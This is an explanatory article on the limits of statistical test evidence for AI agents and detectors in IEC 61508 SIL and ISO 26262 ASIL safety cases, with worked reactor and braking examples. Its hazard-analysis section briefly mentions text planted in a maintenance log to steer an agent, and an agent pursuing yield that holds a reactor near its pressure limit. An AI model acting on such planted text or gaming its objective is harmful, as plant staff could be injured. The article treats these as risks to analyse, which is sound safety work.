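# Statistical reliability evidence for AI components in IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 safety cases, and its limits for SIL and ASIL

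## What SIL and ASIL mean, and what counts as statistical evidence about an AI component

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for safety functions that electrical, electronic and programmable systems carry out in industry. ISO 26262 is the corresponding standard for road vehicles. Both grade how much integrity a safety function needs. IEC 61508 uses safety integrity levels, from SIL 1 up to SIL 4, and ISO 26262 uses automotive safety integrity levels, from ASIL A up to ASIL D.

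Suppose an agent, meaning a language model that runs in a loop and can operate other software, monitors the pressure in a chemical vessel and closes the feed valve when the pressure climbs too high. It completes 500 test runs without a dangerous error, and its developer wants to call it "SIL 2". At 95% confidence, the 500 clean runs support a failure probability below about 0.006 per run, which is under the SIL 2 limit of 0.01 for a rarely used function. But a SIL applies to the whole protective function, including the sensor and valve, and the 0.006 figure holds only for situations like those tested. IEC 61508 also requires evidence about how people specified and built the agent, which no number of test runs can provide.

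In *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) relayed reports from safety assessors about other developers who gather operating experience, "put in the numbers" and conclude that their software is "good for" SIL 2, 3 or 4. They were writing about conventional software, and judged that this generally won't work.

### Safety functions and how they fail

IEC 61508 defines harm as physical injury or damage to health, and a hazard as a potential source of harm. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and safety is freedom from unacceptable risk. Ladkin (2008), in *An Overview of IEC 61508 on E/E/PE Functional Safety*, criticises most of these definitions. The standard ties tolerable risk to the current values of society. By that test, Ladkin points out, German roads with more than 5,000 deaths a year count as safe, because people go on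 driving. The criticism is fair, and it matters in practice because every SIL rests on a social judgement that test data cannot replace.

A safety function is an action that a system must perform to reach or keep a safe state for a given hazard. IEC (2005) gives the example of a machine with a rotating blade and an interlock that prevents operation while the cover is open. In the vessel, the hazard is overpressure and the safety function is to close the valve when the pressure exceeds a set limit. IEC (2022) shows the equipment that performs such a function as a chain of input devices, a controller and output devices. The agent is only the middle part of this chain.

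Engineers specify both what a safety function does and how likely it is to do it satisfactorily. Omron's *How Do The Requirements Of IEC 61508 Change*, which reproduces IEC guidance, treats these separately, and the SIL grades only the likelihood. An agent that always closes a valve at the specified pressure will have an excellent test record, but it won't protect anyone if that pressure is wrong.

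A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A statistical result is one piece of that evidence among several. It is often judged against a preset pass mark, such as "failure probability below 0.001 at 95% confidence". We call such a pass mark an evidential threshold, a term that comes from neither standard.

Failures are of two kinds. A random hardware failure happens at an unpredictable time because a physical part has degraded. A systematic failure has a definite cause in the specification, design, data or procedures, and goes away only when someone changes that cause. Texas Instruments' *Types of Faults and Quantitative Random Hardware Failure Metrics* (2020) gives a car whose specification calls for square wheels as an example of a systematic fault.

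IEC 61508 reserves its random category for hardware, and nothing has worn out when a model misreads a pressure trend, so an agent's mistakes count as systematic failures. The fit is a little awkward. *Random Failure*, from the drilling contractors' association IADC, quotes a technical report in which systematic failures occur with probability 1 whenever certain conditions hold, but an agent can pass a task and then fail the identical task an hour later. The same report classifies human slips from inattention or tiredness as random, and an agent's lapses resemble those slips more than they resemble a corroded contact. Engineers dispute whether probabilities apply to systematic failures at all.

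### The SIL bands

IEC 61508 sets a numerical range for each SIL, using one of two measures. For a function that faces a demand no more than once a year (low demand mode), the measure is the average probability of dangerous failure on demand (PFD). For a function that faces demands more often or works continuously, it is the average frequency of dangerous failure per hour (PFH).

| Level | Low demand: average PFD | High demand or continuous: PFH (per hour) |
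|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to below 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to below 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to below 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ |

IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), the committee draft of Part 4 for the standard's third edition, sets the lowest failure targets for a single safety-related system at 10⁻⁵ per demand and 10⁻⁹ per hour, the lower limits of SIL 4. It treats these limits as what relatively complex systems can achieve at present. Process engineers often quote the risk reduction factor, which is the reciprocal of the PFD. On a wall chart from the instrument maker PR electronics, a factor of 200 (a PFD of 0.005) corresponds to SIL 2.

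It is easy to choose the wrong column for an agent, because agents tend to handle frequent demands. Suppose the pressure agent faces ten real demands an hour. The same 500 test runs that gave a bound of 0.006 per demand then give a bound of 0.06 dangerous failures per hour, which is 60,000 times the SIL 2 limit in the right-hand column.

The failure count also depends on what counts as "dangerous". Ladkin and Littlewood imagine a reactor whose temperature sensor falsely reports a spike. The safety function should respond but does not, and no harm results because the vessel was never hot. They would count that as a failure when assessing the software's reliability, even though no dangerous condition existed. A log of 500 runs with "no dangerous errors" may therefore omit failures that an assessor would count, and the developer has to show which events were left out.

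### ASIL and the hardware figures in ISO 26262

An ASIL sets how strictly a manufacturer must specify, design and verify the parts of a vehicle whose malfunction could create an unreasonable risk. Where ordinary quality management is enough, the label is QM instead of an ASIL. ISO 26262 sets no permitted failure rate for ASIL D software and has no failure-rate bands for software comparable to the SIL bands.

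The numbers in Part 5 of ISO 26262 are for the probabilistic metric for random hardware failures (PMHF). In the 2018 edition, PMHF is the average probability of failure per hour over the operating lifetime of the vehicle system in question, a measure that reliability engineers had not commonly used, according to *Calculating Probability Metric for Random Hardware Failures (PMHF)* (2018). Part 5 also has two other hardware metrics. The single-point fault metric expresses how well the design prevents a single hardware fault from violating a safety goal. The latent-fault metric does the same for faults that stay undetected until another fault combines with them.

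| Hardware target | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|
| PMHF, per hour | below 10⁻⁷ | below 10⁻⁷ | below 10⁻⁸ |
| Single-point fault metric | at least 90% | at least 97% | at least 99% |
| Latent-fault metric | at least 60% | at least 80% | at least 90% |

Chipmakers quote the same PMHF limits in FIT (failures per billion hours), so the limit for ASIL D is 10 FIT. Infineon's *AURIX™ MCU* also describes an alternative to the PMHF, in which the manufacturer evaluates each cause of a safety goal violation separately. It states that engineers perform the underlying failure analysis only on hardware.

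The PMHF counts only random hardware failures, so a vision network that overlooks a cyclist while running on a fault-free chip adds nothing to it. A car could comfortably meet the ASIL D target and still overlook a cyclist every week. For the same reason, the network's maker could not convert a fleet record of 10⁻⁸ errors per hour into a PMHF.

IEC 61508 has a milder version of the same gap. Texas Instruments notes that both standards exclude systematic failures from their random hardware calculations, so the PFH that a vendor computes for a controller covers the electronics but not the software. IEC's 2025 draft states that the probability of systematic failures "cannot in general be quantified", but it allows a claim that the function achieves its numerical target once every requirement in the standard has been met. Software can therefore be assigned a SIL band through compliance, without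 anyone measuring its failure rate.

### What people mean by "the SIL of a component"

The phrase conflates the level somebody requires, the level a part can support, and the level a finished function reaches. Trade usage encourages this confusion. *Chemical Engineering*, for example, describes a SIL as both a measure of the risk reduction required and a way to represent the risk reduction achieved.

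The required SIL comes from the hazard and is set before anyone chooses a component. If overpressure in a vessel calls for a SIL 2 function, it does so whether a relay, an industrial controller or a language model makes the decision. The IEC guidance that appears in Omron's *What Is A Safety Integrity Level (SIL)?* assigns the SIL only to the safety function, not to the equipment that performs all or part of it. An AI agent therefore cannot acquire a SIL by performing well in tests.

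When a vendor sells a "SIL 2 valve", the label describes the valve's capability. Omron's *What Is Meant By A SILn System, Subsystem Or Component?* explains that such a part can support safety functions up to SIL 2. This capability is also called a "claim limit" because it caps the SIL that anyone may claim for a function that uses the part. For systematic failures, IEC 61508 rates an element's systematic capability from SC 1 to SC 4. Omron's *What Does Software Safety Integrity Mean* similarly defines "SILn software" as shorthand for software whose developers used techniques suited to a particular function at that level.

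In *SILs and Security Levels*, a contributor to a system safety mailing list adds that IEC 61508 does not formally define "achieved SIL" or "SIL capability". Its nearest concept is the compliant item, a subsystem or element that comes with specified information such as failure rates, fault tolerance, diagnostic coverage and systematic capability. The 500 runs would supply at most one of these pieces of information.

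It is also harder to say where the component ends when it is an agent. Ladkin and Littlewood explain that software inherits the SIL of the function it serves, and that this SIL extends to the smallest unit the developer can show to be modular. For the pressure agent, that unit probably includes the model, the prompt, any stored memory and the code for every tool that can influence the valve. Anyone who wanted to leave one of these out would first have to show that it cannot affect the decision.

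A finished function can fall short of the required level even when all its parts carry the right label. Omron gives the example of incorrect installation. Schneider Electric's *Average Frequency of Dangerous Failure [h-1] (PFH)* describes adding the PFH values along the chain and comparing the sum with the limit for the level. Small PFDs in a simple chain add in roughly the same way, so if the agent's failure probability may be as high as 0.006, only 0.004 remains for the sensor and the valve before the function drops out of SIL 2. ABB describes verifying a function's SIL as far more than a quantitative exercise, since the architecture and the systematic capability of the parts also have to suffice.

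The draft third edition of IEC 61508 makes the separation clearer. BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* reproduces the draft scope of Part 1, where a note allows engineers to apply the standard to parts of a safety function but rules out a "final SIL statement" for such a part. The list of changes in IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026) also includes a clearer distinction between the required SIL and the achieved systematic capability. Voting on that text closed on 13 November 2026, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* expects publication in early 2027. Until then the 2010 edition applies, and it already attaches the SIL to the safety function.

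### What reliability data on an AI component look like

An AI component is a trained model together with the software that turns its output into a decision or an action. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) lists the forms it takes: models that map inputs to labels or forecasts, assistants that advise a person who stays in charge, embedded systems that couple perception to physical control, and agents that call tools, keep state and change things in digital or physical environments, alone or in groups. A camera model that spots a hand near a blade is an AI component, and so is an agent that closes a valve. An AI system that only helps engineers write or test conventional safety software is a development tool, not an AI component, and the draft scope of Part 3 from BSI deals with such tools under separate requirements.

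The most common measure of an AI agent is its success rate, the share of benchmark tasks it completes, usually with one attempt at each. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured aspects of reliability that this rate does not capture. They tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 general assistant tasks and 26 airline customer service tasks. Each model attempted each task five times. They also reworded the instructions, changed the format of the tools' data and injected faults such as failed tool calls. They then computed twelve metrics, grouped under consistency, robustness, predictability and safety.

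Their measure of outcome consistency shows how much such metrics differ from a PFD. If an agent succeeds on a share *p* of its attempts at a task, the task scores (2*p* − 1)², and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. Five successes out of five give 1, four give 0.36 and three give 0.04. Five failures out of five also give 1, so an agent that fails every attempt gets a perfect score. The metric separates steady from erratic behaviour, which is useful when designing safeguards.

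The safety score has a different problem. It equals 1 minus the product of how often an agent violates a constraint and how severe the violations are on average, where a low-severity violation weighs 0.25 and a high-severity one weighs 1. An agent that commits a grave violation in 1% of tasks scores 0.99. So does an agent that commits a trivial one in 4% of tasks. Read as a PFD, the 1% of grave violations would land in the SIL 1 band, and the score alone gives no way to tell which agent is which. Rabanser and colleagues know that averages conceal rare disasters, and they keep safety out of their overall reliability score for that reason. They also used a language model to judge the violations, and say that this brings reliability concerns of its own. (Their summary of SIL 4 as a dangerous failure probability below 10⁻⁵ is off by a factor of ten: the band begins below 10⁻⁴.)

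Their main finding was that 24 months of rapid gains in capability brought only small gains in overall reliability. Recent models committed markedly fewer violations, but outcome consistency stayed low for all models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. This weakens any safety-case argument that a newer model must be more consistent because it has a higher success rate. How the developer arrived at 500 runs also matters. If the runs were five attempts at each of 100 tasks, they would cover only 100 situations, and the repeats would mostly be evidence about the agent's consistency within each situation.

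The other main source of evidence is field data, which compare the number of failures with some measure of exposure. Pan and colleagues suggest miles, task-hours or tool calls. They say operators rarely record exposure, so published incidents yield counts but not rates. Hours are the natural measure for a function that operates continuously, because its target is a PFH. They can be badly misleading for a function that acts only on rare demands. If the pressure in the vessel stays normal for 10,000 hours, the agent has faced no demands, and the log contains no evidence about its PFD.

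## Determining the required SIL or ASIL from the hazard

The level a safety function needs depends on how bad the accident would be, how often it could begin and what else could stop it. Both standards give a procedure for determining the level from these factors. In IEC 61508, reliability data on an AI component can only support an estimate of how often the component creates a dangerous situation that the safety function then has to deal with. The ISO 26262 procedure doesn't use reliability data on the component.

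### From hazard to SIL

IEC 61508 begins with the equipment under control, which is the machine or plant that can do harm, and the control system that runs it day to day. A draft of Part 1 for the first edition (IEC, 1997) requires analysts to identify the hazardous events, trace the sequences that lead to them, and estimate their likelihood and consequences. The analysis must cover faults, foreseeable misuse and unusual operating modes. In process plants this usually means a hazard and operability study (HAZOP). *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026) describes it as a workshop in which specialists go through the plant section by section and combine guidewords such as "more" or "reverse" with quantities such as pressure or flow. For "more pressure" in a vessel, they look for causes, consequences and existing barriers.

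An agent adds causes to that list, including some that involve no mistake on its part. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that AI developers tend to equate safety with a system meeting its intent, while safety engineers also look for harm that the intent itself can cause. An agent told to maximise yield may hold a reactor close to its pressure limit all year and score perfectly on its own tests. BSI's draft scope also requires analysts to consider malevolent and unauthorised actions, which for an agent would include text planted in a maintenance log to steer its decisions.

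The analysts then need a tolerable frequency for each hazardous event. According to Lundteigen, the offshore industry often tolerates the loss of a main safety function, such as the escape routes, no more than once in 10,000 years. The limit for a single event that could lead to such a loss is typically ten times stricter, at 10⁻⁵ a year. Dividing the frequency without protection by the tolerable frequency gives the necessary risk reduction. In one of Lundteigen's examples, a tank would exceed its design pressure once in 5 years without protection and the limit is once in 10,000 years, so the risk must be reduced by a factor of 2,000. A single safety function could achieve this with a PFD of 0.0005, which is SIL 3. Because the required SIL depends on the other protection as well as the hazard, a SIL 2 function with a PFD of 0.01 would also be enough if a second device of another type fails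 no more than 5% of the time.

Part 5 of IEC 61508 offers several methods for determining the SIL, all as guidance. One of the two common methods is the risk graph, which is a decision tree. Wood's *What is Good Practice for the Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems* shows the one used at the Ineos chlorine works in Runcorn, England. Analysts pick a consequence category, note whether people are exposed for more than 10% of the time, judge whether they could escape, and read off the SIL in the column for the demand rate. Each column covers a tenfold range of demand rates, such as 0.1 to 1 demands a year, and moving to the next lower column generally reduces the SIL by one level.

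Of 4,460 protective systems classified at the Runcorn site, none were SIL 3, 140 were SIL 2 and 1,120 were SIL 1. The other 3,200 needed a risk reduction of less than a factor of ten, which is too little for any SIL. On a site like this, most disputes about an agent would therefore concern SIL 1, SIL 2 or no SIL.

Layer of protection analysis (LOPA) uses numbers instead of branches. Analysts list each cause of the hazardous event in its own row of a table. They multiply the frequency of each cause by the failure probability of every protection layer that works against it, then add up the rows and compare the total with the limit. In Lundteigen's example, a tank's existing layers would allow an explosion once in 833 years, while the limit is once in 10,000 years. Adding a function with a PFD of 0.05, which is SIL 1, reduces the frequency to about once in 16,700 years.

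### A reactor whose set-points an agent adjusts

Suppose that an agent adjusts the temperature and feed set-points of a chemical reactor and, for simplicity, that nothing else can cause overpressure. The agent causes 0.5 excursions a year, where an excursion is a rise in pressure to the point where protection must act. A trip with its own sensor, logic and shut-off valve should then stop the feed. If the trip fails, a mechanical relief valve with a PFD of 0.01 should open. The company tolerates 10⁻⁵ ruptures a year.

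With the relief valve alone, the vessel would rupture 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005 times a year, or once in 200 years. That is 500 times too often, and the trip has to supply the difference:

required PFD of the trip = 10⁻⁵ ÷ (0.5 × 0.01) = 0.002

This falls in the SIL 2 band, so the trip needs SIL 2. The only figure in the calculation that comes from the agent is its rate of 0.5 excursions a year. Better data on the agent change that rate, and therefore the requirement on the trip.

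| Excursions a year caused by the agent | Required PFD of the trip | Required SIL of the trip | SIL of the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.002 | SIL 2 | none |
| 0.2 | 0.005 | SIL 2 | none |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | boundary of SIL 1 and SIL 2 | none |
| 0.088 | 0.011 | SIL 1 | none |

The demand rate is therefore the legitimate place to use an agent's record in the SIL calculation. This is useful because a SIL 1 trip is cheaper to build and maintain than a SIL 2 trip. But the data must measure excursions per year of operation. A success rate on benchmark tasks cannot be used in the formula, since nobody knows how many such tasks a year of running the reactor contains or how many failed tasks would end in an excursion.

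The formula also changes when excursions exceed one a year, because the trip leaves low demand mode and its target becomes a PFH. With the relief valve in place, the trip can have 10⁻⁵ ÷ 0.01 = 0.001 dangerous failures a year, about 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is SIL 2. Whether the agent then causes 2 excursions a year or 200 makes little difference, because a failed trip will soon meet a demand (provided that somebody repairs it after the first demand it misses). The process industry standard IEC 61511 (IEC, 2003) likewise says that engineers who take the SIL of an on-demand function from the hourly table may not use the demand rate to determine it.

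Two of the simplifying assumptions need checking in any real case. One is that the agent is the only cause. If a sticking outlet valve added 0.4 excursions a year, the trip would need a PFD of at most 0.0025 even with a flawless agent, so evidence about the agent could not lower the requirement to SIL 1. The other is that the relief valve protects against anything the agent can do. Lundteigen enters a layer in the table only where it is relevant to the cause. An agent that raised the temperature and the feed together might start a reaction too fast for the valve to vent, and the valve's entry in that row would then be 1 instead of 0.01.

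IEC 61511 also requires the operator to compare the actual demand rate with the one assumed when the SIL was set. If the agent causes 0.9 excursions a year instead of 0.088, a trip that just met its requirement of 0.011 now has a probability of failure on demand about ten times too high, even though the trip itself has not changed.

### The floor of 10⁻⁵ failures per hour

Suppose the developer presents data supporting a rate of only 0.001 excursions a year. The formula then gives a required PFD of 1, so the plant would need no trip. It would rely on the agent's record instead of a safety function, even though the agent had met none of the requirements for safety functions.

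IEC 61508 sets conditions on the dangerous failure rate that a plant may claim for a control system not designated as safety-related. The rule is in clause 7.5.2.4 of the 1997 draft, and Omron's *Do Control Systems That Place Demands On A Safety-Related System Have To*, which reproduces IEC guidance from 2005, cites the same clause of Part 1. The plant must support the claimed rate with data and may not claim a rate lower than 10⁻⁵ per hour. The analysts must identify all reasonably foreseeable dangerous failure modes. The control system must also be separate from and independent of the safety-related systems, which rules out an agent that can edit the trip's settings.

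The upper limit of the SIL 1 band is 10⁻⁵ per hour. Anyone who claims a lower rate is in effect claiming SIL 1 performance or better, and must designate the control system as safety-related and meet the requirements for the corresponding level. A claim of 0.001 excursions a year, about 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, obliges the developer to satisfy all the requirements for SIL 2, but does not by itself give the agent that level.

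IEC 61511 has the same floor in clause 8.2.2. The 2003 text forbids assuming a dangerous failure rate "better than" 10⁻⁵ per hour for a control system that does not conform to the standard and places a demand on a protection layer. In the 2016 text, as read out by Ed Marszal of the consultancy Kenexis in a podcast on the standard, the floor applies to the average frequency of dangerous failures of a control system "as an initiating source". Marszal has worked on the corresponding American committee since 1994 and says no clause draws more complaints.

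The complaints are partly justified. Over the 8,760 hours in a year, the floor works out to about 0.088 failures, or one in 11 years, and most companies round it to 0.1 a year. At that rate, a plant with 100 control loops would have ten dangerous failures a year, far more than occur in practice. Marszal concedes this but still defends the number, partly because operators often switch a loop to manual or modify it without formal review. Agents are at least as exposed to unreviewed changes, since someone can change a prompt or a model version in a minute.

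The customary 0.1 failures a year is acceptable as a default for ordinary control loops because engineers have decades of experience with them and find the figure pessimistic. Nobody has that experience with agents, so a team that enters 0.1 in its LOPA for an agent because the company's table lists 0.1 for "control system failure" is using a figure for a different kind of equipment. The floor limits how low a claimed failure rate may be, but it isn't evidence that an agent achieves that rate.

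IEC accepts supporting data from three sources: operating experience in a similar application, a reliability analysis by a recognised procedure, or an industry database on generic equipment. No generic failure rate could cover an agent whose behaviour depends on its model, prompt and tools, and a conventional reliability analysis would mostly describe the computer it runs on. That leaves operating experience. Showing a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour at 95% confidence takes about 300,000 hours without a dangerous failure (three times the reciprocal of the rate), which is 34 years on one reactor. Thirty-four reactors could accumulate those hours in a year if they all ran the same version of the agent under comparable conditions. Showing even the less demanding rate of 0.5 excursions a year takes six reactor-years without an excursion.

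A developer who manages all this can enter 0.088 a year, which relaxes the trip's requirement to a PFD of 0.011, or SIL 1. With the customary 0.1, however, the requirement is exactly 0.01, and Lundteigen, who takes the stricter level when a value lies on the boundary, would assign SIL 2. A safety case is weak if its SIL depends on whether 0.088 is rounded up, so the sensible course is to build the SIL 2 trip. In this example, three decades of perfect operation might lower the requirement by one level, and no further evidence could lower it again unless the agent became a safety-related system.

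A similar limit applies when the agent is meant to be part of the protection. The pressure agent's 500 clean test runs supported a failure probability below about 0.006. Under clause 9.3.2 of IEC 61511, as Kenexis explains it, a control system outside the standard can be credited with a risk reduction of at most 10. A LOPA would therefore assign the agent a failure probability of 0.1 at best, about 17 times the bound from its tests. Even that credit requires documentation, regular testing, protection against tampering and control of changes. If the agent's own failure started the excursion, it should get no credit, because whatever made it raise the pressure may also prevent it from detecting the problem.

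Credit for a tenfold risk reduction is still useful. At Runcorn, most of the systems that needed less than a tenfold reduction were part of the ordinary control system, and an agent could plausibly do some of their work.

### From hazard to ASIL

Part 3 of ISO 26262 (ISO, *Road vehicles*, 2018) sets out the procedure in sequence: define the item (the vehicle system under study), carry out a hazard analysis and risk assessment, and then develop a functional safety concept. Analysts combine each possible malfunction with a driving situation to form a hazardous event, and rate that event on three scales. Severity (S) is the harm to people, exposure (E) is how often the driving situation occurs, and controllability (C) is how well the people involved can avoid the harm by reacting in time.

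| Rating | Severity | Exposure, as share of driving time | Controllability: people able to avoid harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Light to moderate injuries | Very low | At least 99% |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | Below 1% | 90% to 99% |
| 3 | Life-threatening or fatal injuries | 1% to 10% | Below 90% |
| 4 | (no such rating) | Above 10% | (no such rating) |

A table in the standard assigns an ASIL to every combination of the three ratings. Engineers remember it as a sum, in which 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives ASIL C, 8 gives ASIL B, 7 gives ASIL A, and anything less is QM. Each scale also has a zero, for events that are harmless, practically impossible or controllable in general, and a zero on any scale means that no ASIL applies. The analysts then write a safety goal for the hazardous event and assign the ASIL to that goal.

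None of the three scales measures how often the item fails. An informative annex to ISO 26262 Part 3 treats the frequency of harm as depending on both exposure and the item's failure rate, but leaves the failure rate out of the classification. The ASIL sets the requirements that will keep failures acceptably rare, so assuming rare failures when determining it would be circular. IEC 61508 avoids this circularity by using the failure rate of one system (the agent) to set the requirement for another (the trip).

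For the same reason, the analysts must rate the item as if it had no safety mechanisms of its own. If the designers plan to check every pedestrian detection against radar before braking, that check cannot lower the ASIL of false braking, even if an earlier model of the car already had it. The analysts may consider measures outside the item that are available and sufficiently independent. Electronic stability control, for instance, can make a fault in another chassis system easier for the driver to handle.

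### False emergency braking

For example, a car brakes hard when a camera-based detector reports a pedestrian. The malfunction is full braking with nobody in the road, and the situation is city traffic with another car close behind. A rear-end collision could cause severe injuries that people would probably survive (S2). Almost every drive includes having a car close behind (E4). The driver behind has perhaps a second to react, so fewer than 90% of drivers would avoid the crash (C3). These illustrative ratings add up to 9, so the safety goal "prevent unjustified emergency braking" gets ASIL C.

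A detector's test results do not affect the ASIL of the safety goal. A detector that brakes falsely once in 1,000 kilometres and one that does so once in a million kilometres both get ASIL C, because the injuries, the traffic and the reaction time are the same for both. The second detector's better record may help later as evidence that the car meets the goal.

Exposure is the share of driving time with a car close behind, whether or not the detector ever makes a mistake. This rating is where a team is most likely to count the detector's record by mistake. The team might reason that false braking affects far less than 1% of driving time and enter E2. That would lower the sum of the severity, exposure and controllability ratings to 7 and the result to ASIL A, which is two levels too low.

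The definition of the item can properly change the rating. If the function operates only at low speed, collisions will be milder, and with S1 the result is ASIL B. The analysts would have to distinguish strictly between a real limit on what the function does and a monitor that cancels unjustified braking. The monitor is a safety mechanism, so it can't justify a lower rating.

The ASIL also covers only hazards from malfunctioning behaviour, because Part 3 of ISO 26262 excludes a system's nominal performance. A memory error that produces a phantom pedestrian is a malfunction. A detector that works as designed but mistakes a shadow for a person has a performance shortfall, which falls under the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF, ISO 21448), as do missed pedestrians. Much of an AI detector's test record concerns this second kind of error, which is another reason the record has little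 bearing on the ASIL.

Controllability is the hardest rating to settle when the car has no driver. A driver might steer around an obstacle or override the brakes, but passengers usually cannot intervene, so C3 is the natural rating for hazards such as unintended steering. An event rated C2 with a driver then moves up one ASIL. For false braking the change may be small, because the driver behind was always the person best placed to prevent the crash. If trials showed that 93% of following drivers stopped in time, C2 and ASIL B would be defensible with or without a driver in the braking car. Such trials measure how people respond, so their results can be used to determine the ASIL.

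How hard the car brakes would matter greatly in those trials. Khlaaf gives an example of a safety requirement that prohibits an automated car from crossing a lane boundary if doing so would force another road user, travelling at a legal speed, to accelerate, decelerate or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared.

ISO 26262 defines controllability by the timely reactions of persons, so a developer cannot base the rating on how well the automated driving system recovers from faults, even though the software drives the car. Recovery software inside the item is a safety mechanism, which the analysts have to ignore when they determine the ASIL. If they rated steering faults C1 because the software recovers from 99.5% of injected faults, the component's test record would lower the rating for faults with S3 and E4 from ASIL D to ASIL B. A separate system that takes over when the first one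 fails might count as an external measure if the developer can show that it is available and sufficiently independent. Without that evidence, the event should be rated C3.

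## Why meeting a SIL or ASIL still takes evidence about development

The reactor's trip needs SIL 2, with a PFD of at most 0.002. Suppose the owner wants the pressure agent to decide when the trip acts, and its developer has now completed 5,000 test runs without a failure. At 95% confidence, the runs support a failure probability below about 0.0006 in situations like those tested, which is well below the target. The trip would still not reach SIL 2 on this evidence, because most of IEC 61508's requirements concern the hardware and the software development process.

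### What a SIL 2 trip has to show

IEC 61508 sets separate requirements for the hardware's probability of failure, its architecture and the systematic capability of the parts. The trip has to meet all of them at SIL 2, and exceeding one requirement cannot make up for missing another.

Engineers calculate the probability of failure by adding the probabilities of random hardware failure along the chain. If the sensor contributes 0.0006, the computer 0.0001 and the valve 0.0012, the total is 0.0019 and the trip passes. The sum leaves out the agent's mistakes because they are systematic failures.

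The architectural constraints cap the SIL according to how many faults the hardware can tolerate and what share of its failures are either harmless or detected by diagnostics (the safe failure fraction). A computer counts as a complex device because nobody can list all the ways it may fail. A complex device without a backup can support SIL 2 only if its safe failure fraction is at least 90%. At 85%, the computer would limit the whole trip to SIL 1, however small its calculated PFD. The cap protects the plant against failure figures that turn out to be too optimistic. Another route uses field data on the hardware instead of the safe failure fraction, but it also sets minimum levels of redundancy.

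The 5,000 runs are evidence only about systematic capability. An element with SC 2 gives enough confidence for a SIL 2 function if people use it as its safety manual prescribes. For an agent, the manual would have to fix the prompt, the tools and the model version. Designers may also combine two sufficiently independent SC 1 elements to support SC 2, but the standard allows such a combination to raise the capability by only one level.

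IEC's draft of Part 1 for the third edition of IEC 61508 requires anyone who claims conformity to demonstrate that they have satisfied every relevant requirement, and a note suggests doing so in a safety case. Dependable field experience can make certain requirements unnecessary, but only for low-complexity systems. IEC 61508 defines these as systems whose components have well-defined failure modes and whose behaviour under fault conditions engineers can determine completely. This definition can cover a relay circuit but not an agent.

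### Routes to systematic capability

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 offers three ways to establish the systematic capability of software. Route 1S requires the developer to follow the standard's requirements for avoiding and controlling systematic faults from the start. Route 2S requires the developer to show that the element is proven in use, with a documented operating history under closely comparable conditions. Route 3S is for existing software whose developers did not follow the standard.

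Route 3S does not work for a language model bought from a supplier when the model has billions of weights and undisclosed training data, because its design and code cannot be fully reviewed. The route requires a precise specification of what the software must do in its new application, design documents detailed enough to show that it does so, and evidence of systematic testing and review of all parts of the design and code. The developer must also identify credible ways for the software to fail and provide measures against them. Operating experience can count towards black-box and probabilistic testing, but it does not replace the review of design and code.

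Route 1S is no easier for a model that someone else has trained. The company that builds the agent can still follow the route for its own code, such as the program that reads the sensor, checks the agent's answer and sends the command to the valve. That program would then have a systematic capability, but the model would not.

### How rigour rises with the level

*Controls and Machine Protection Systems* (2016) gives the usual reason why software standards prescribe methods instead of failure rates. Measuring the failure probability directly is not feasible for systematic faults, so the standards use tables that call for more rigorous methods at higher integrity levels.

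For each SIL, Part 3 of IEC 61508 marks each technique as highly recommended, recommended, neutral or not recommended. A developer who leaves out a highly recommended technique has to justify the choice to the assessor. Part 6 of ISO 26262, which covers software, has similar tables for the four ASILs. The demands grow with the level. For example, the requirements for code coverage, meaning how much of the program the tests exercise, become stricter.

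| What the tests should exercise | Highly recommended in IEC 61508 at | Highly recommended in ISO 26262 at |
|---|---|---|
| Every statement | SIL 2, 3 and 4 | ASIL A and B |
| Every branch | SIL 3 and 4 | ASIL B, C and D |
| Every condition that can change a decision by itself (MC/DC) | SIL 4 | ASIL D |

Statement coverage drops to "recommended" at ASIL C and D because tests that take every branch also execute every reachable statement. Developers of conventional software for the braking system, which has an ASIL C goal, would therefore normally aim for full branch coverage.

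The IEC tables also recommend probabilistic testing for software modules from SIL 2 upwards, so the standard accepts the kind of evidence that the agent's developer has collected. But this is only one of dozens of rows, and others cover specification, design methods, static analysis and the handling of changes. The draft of the third edition adds minimum levels of independence for the people who verify, validate and assess the system, which the developer cannot meet by running more tests.

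### What carries over to a trained model

The usual measures assume that people write down what the software should do and then write code that does it. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), which reproduces the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, describes machine learning as driven more by data than by a specification, and lists the lack of a prior specification among the obstacles to verification.

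| Measure | Pressure trip in conventional code | Trained pedestrian detector |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | States the pressure limit and the time allowed for closing the valve | Can state the required detection distance, but not which pixels make up a pedestrian |
| Traceability | Links each requirement to particular lines of code | Links requirements to training data and tests, but not to particular weights |
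| Code coverage | Reveals logic that no test has exercised | Reveals gaps only in the program around the model |
| Review | An engineer can read and check the logic | Reviewers can check data, labels, training scripts and results, but not the weights line by line |
| Change control | Covers code and settings | Has to cover data, weights and, for an agent, prompts and tools |

Code coverage is the most misleading of these measures, because the tools still produce a score. A program that runs a neural network executes nearly the same instructions for every image, so a single photograph can bring statement coverage close to 100%, even if the network's weights are random.

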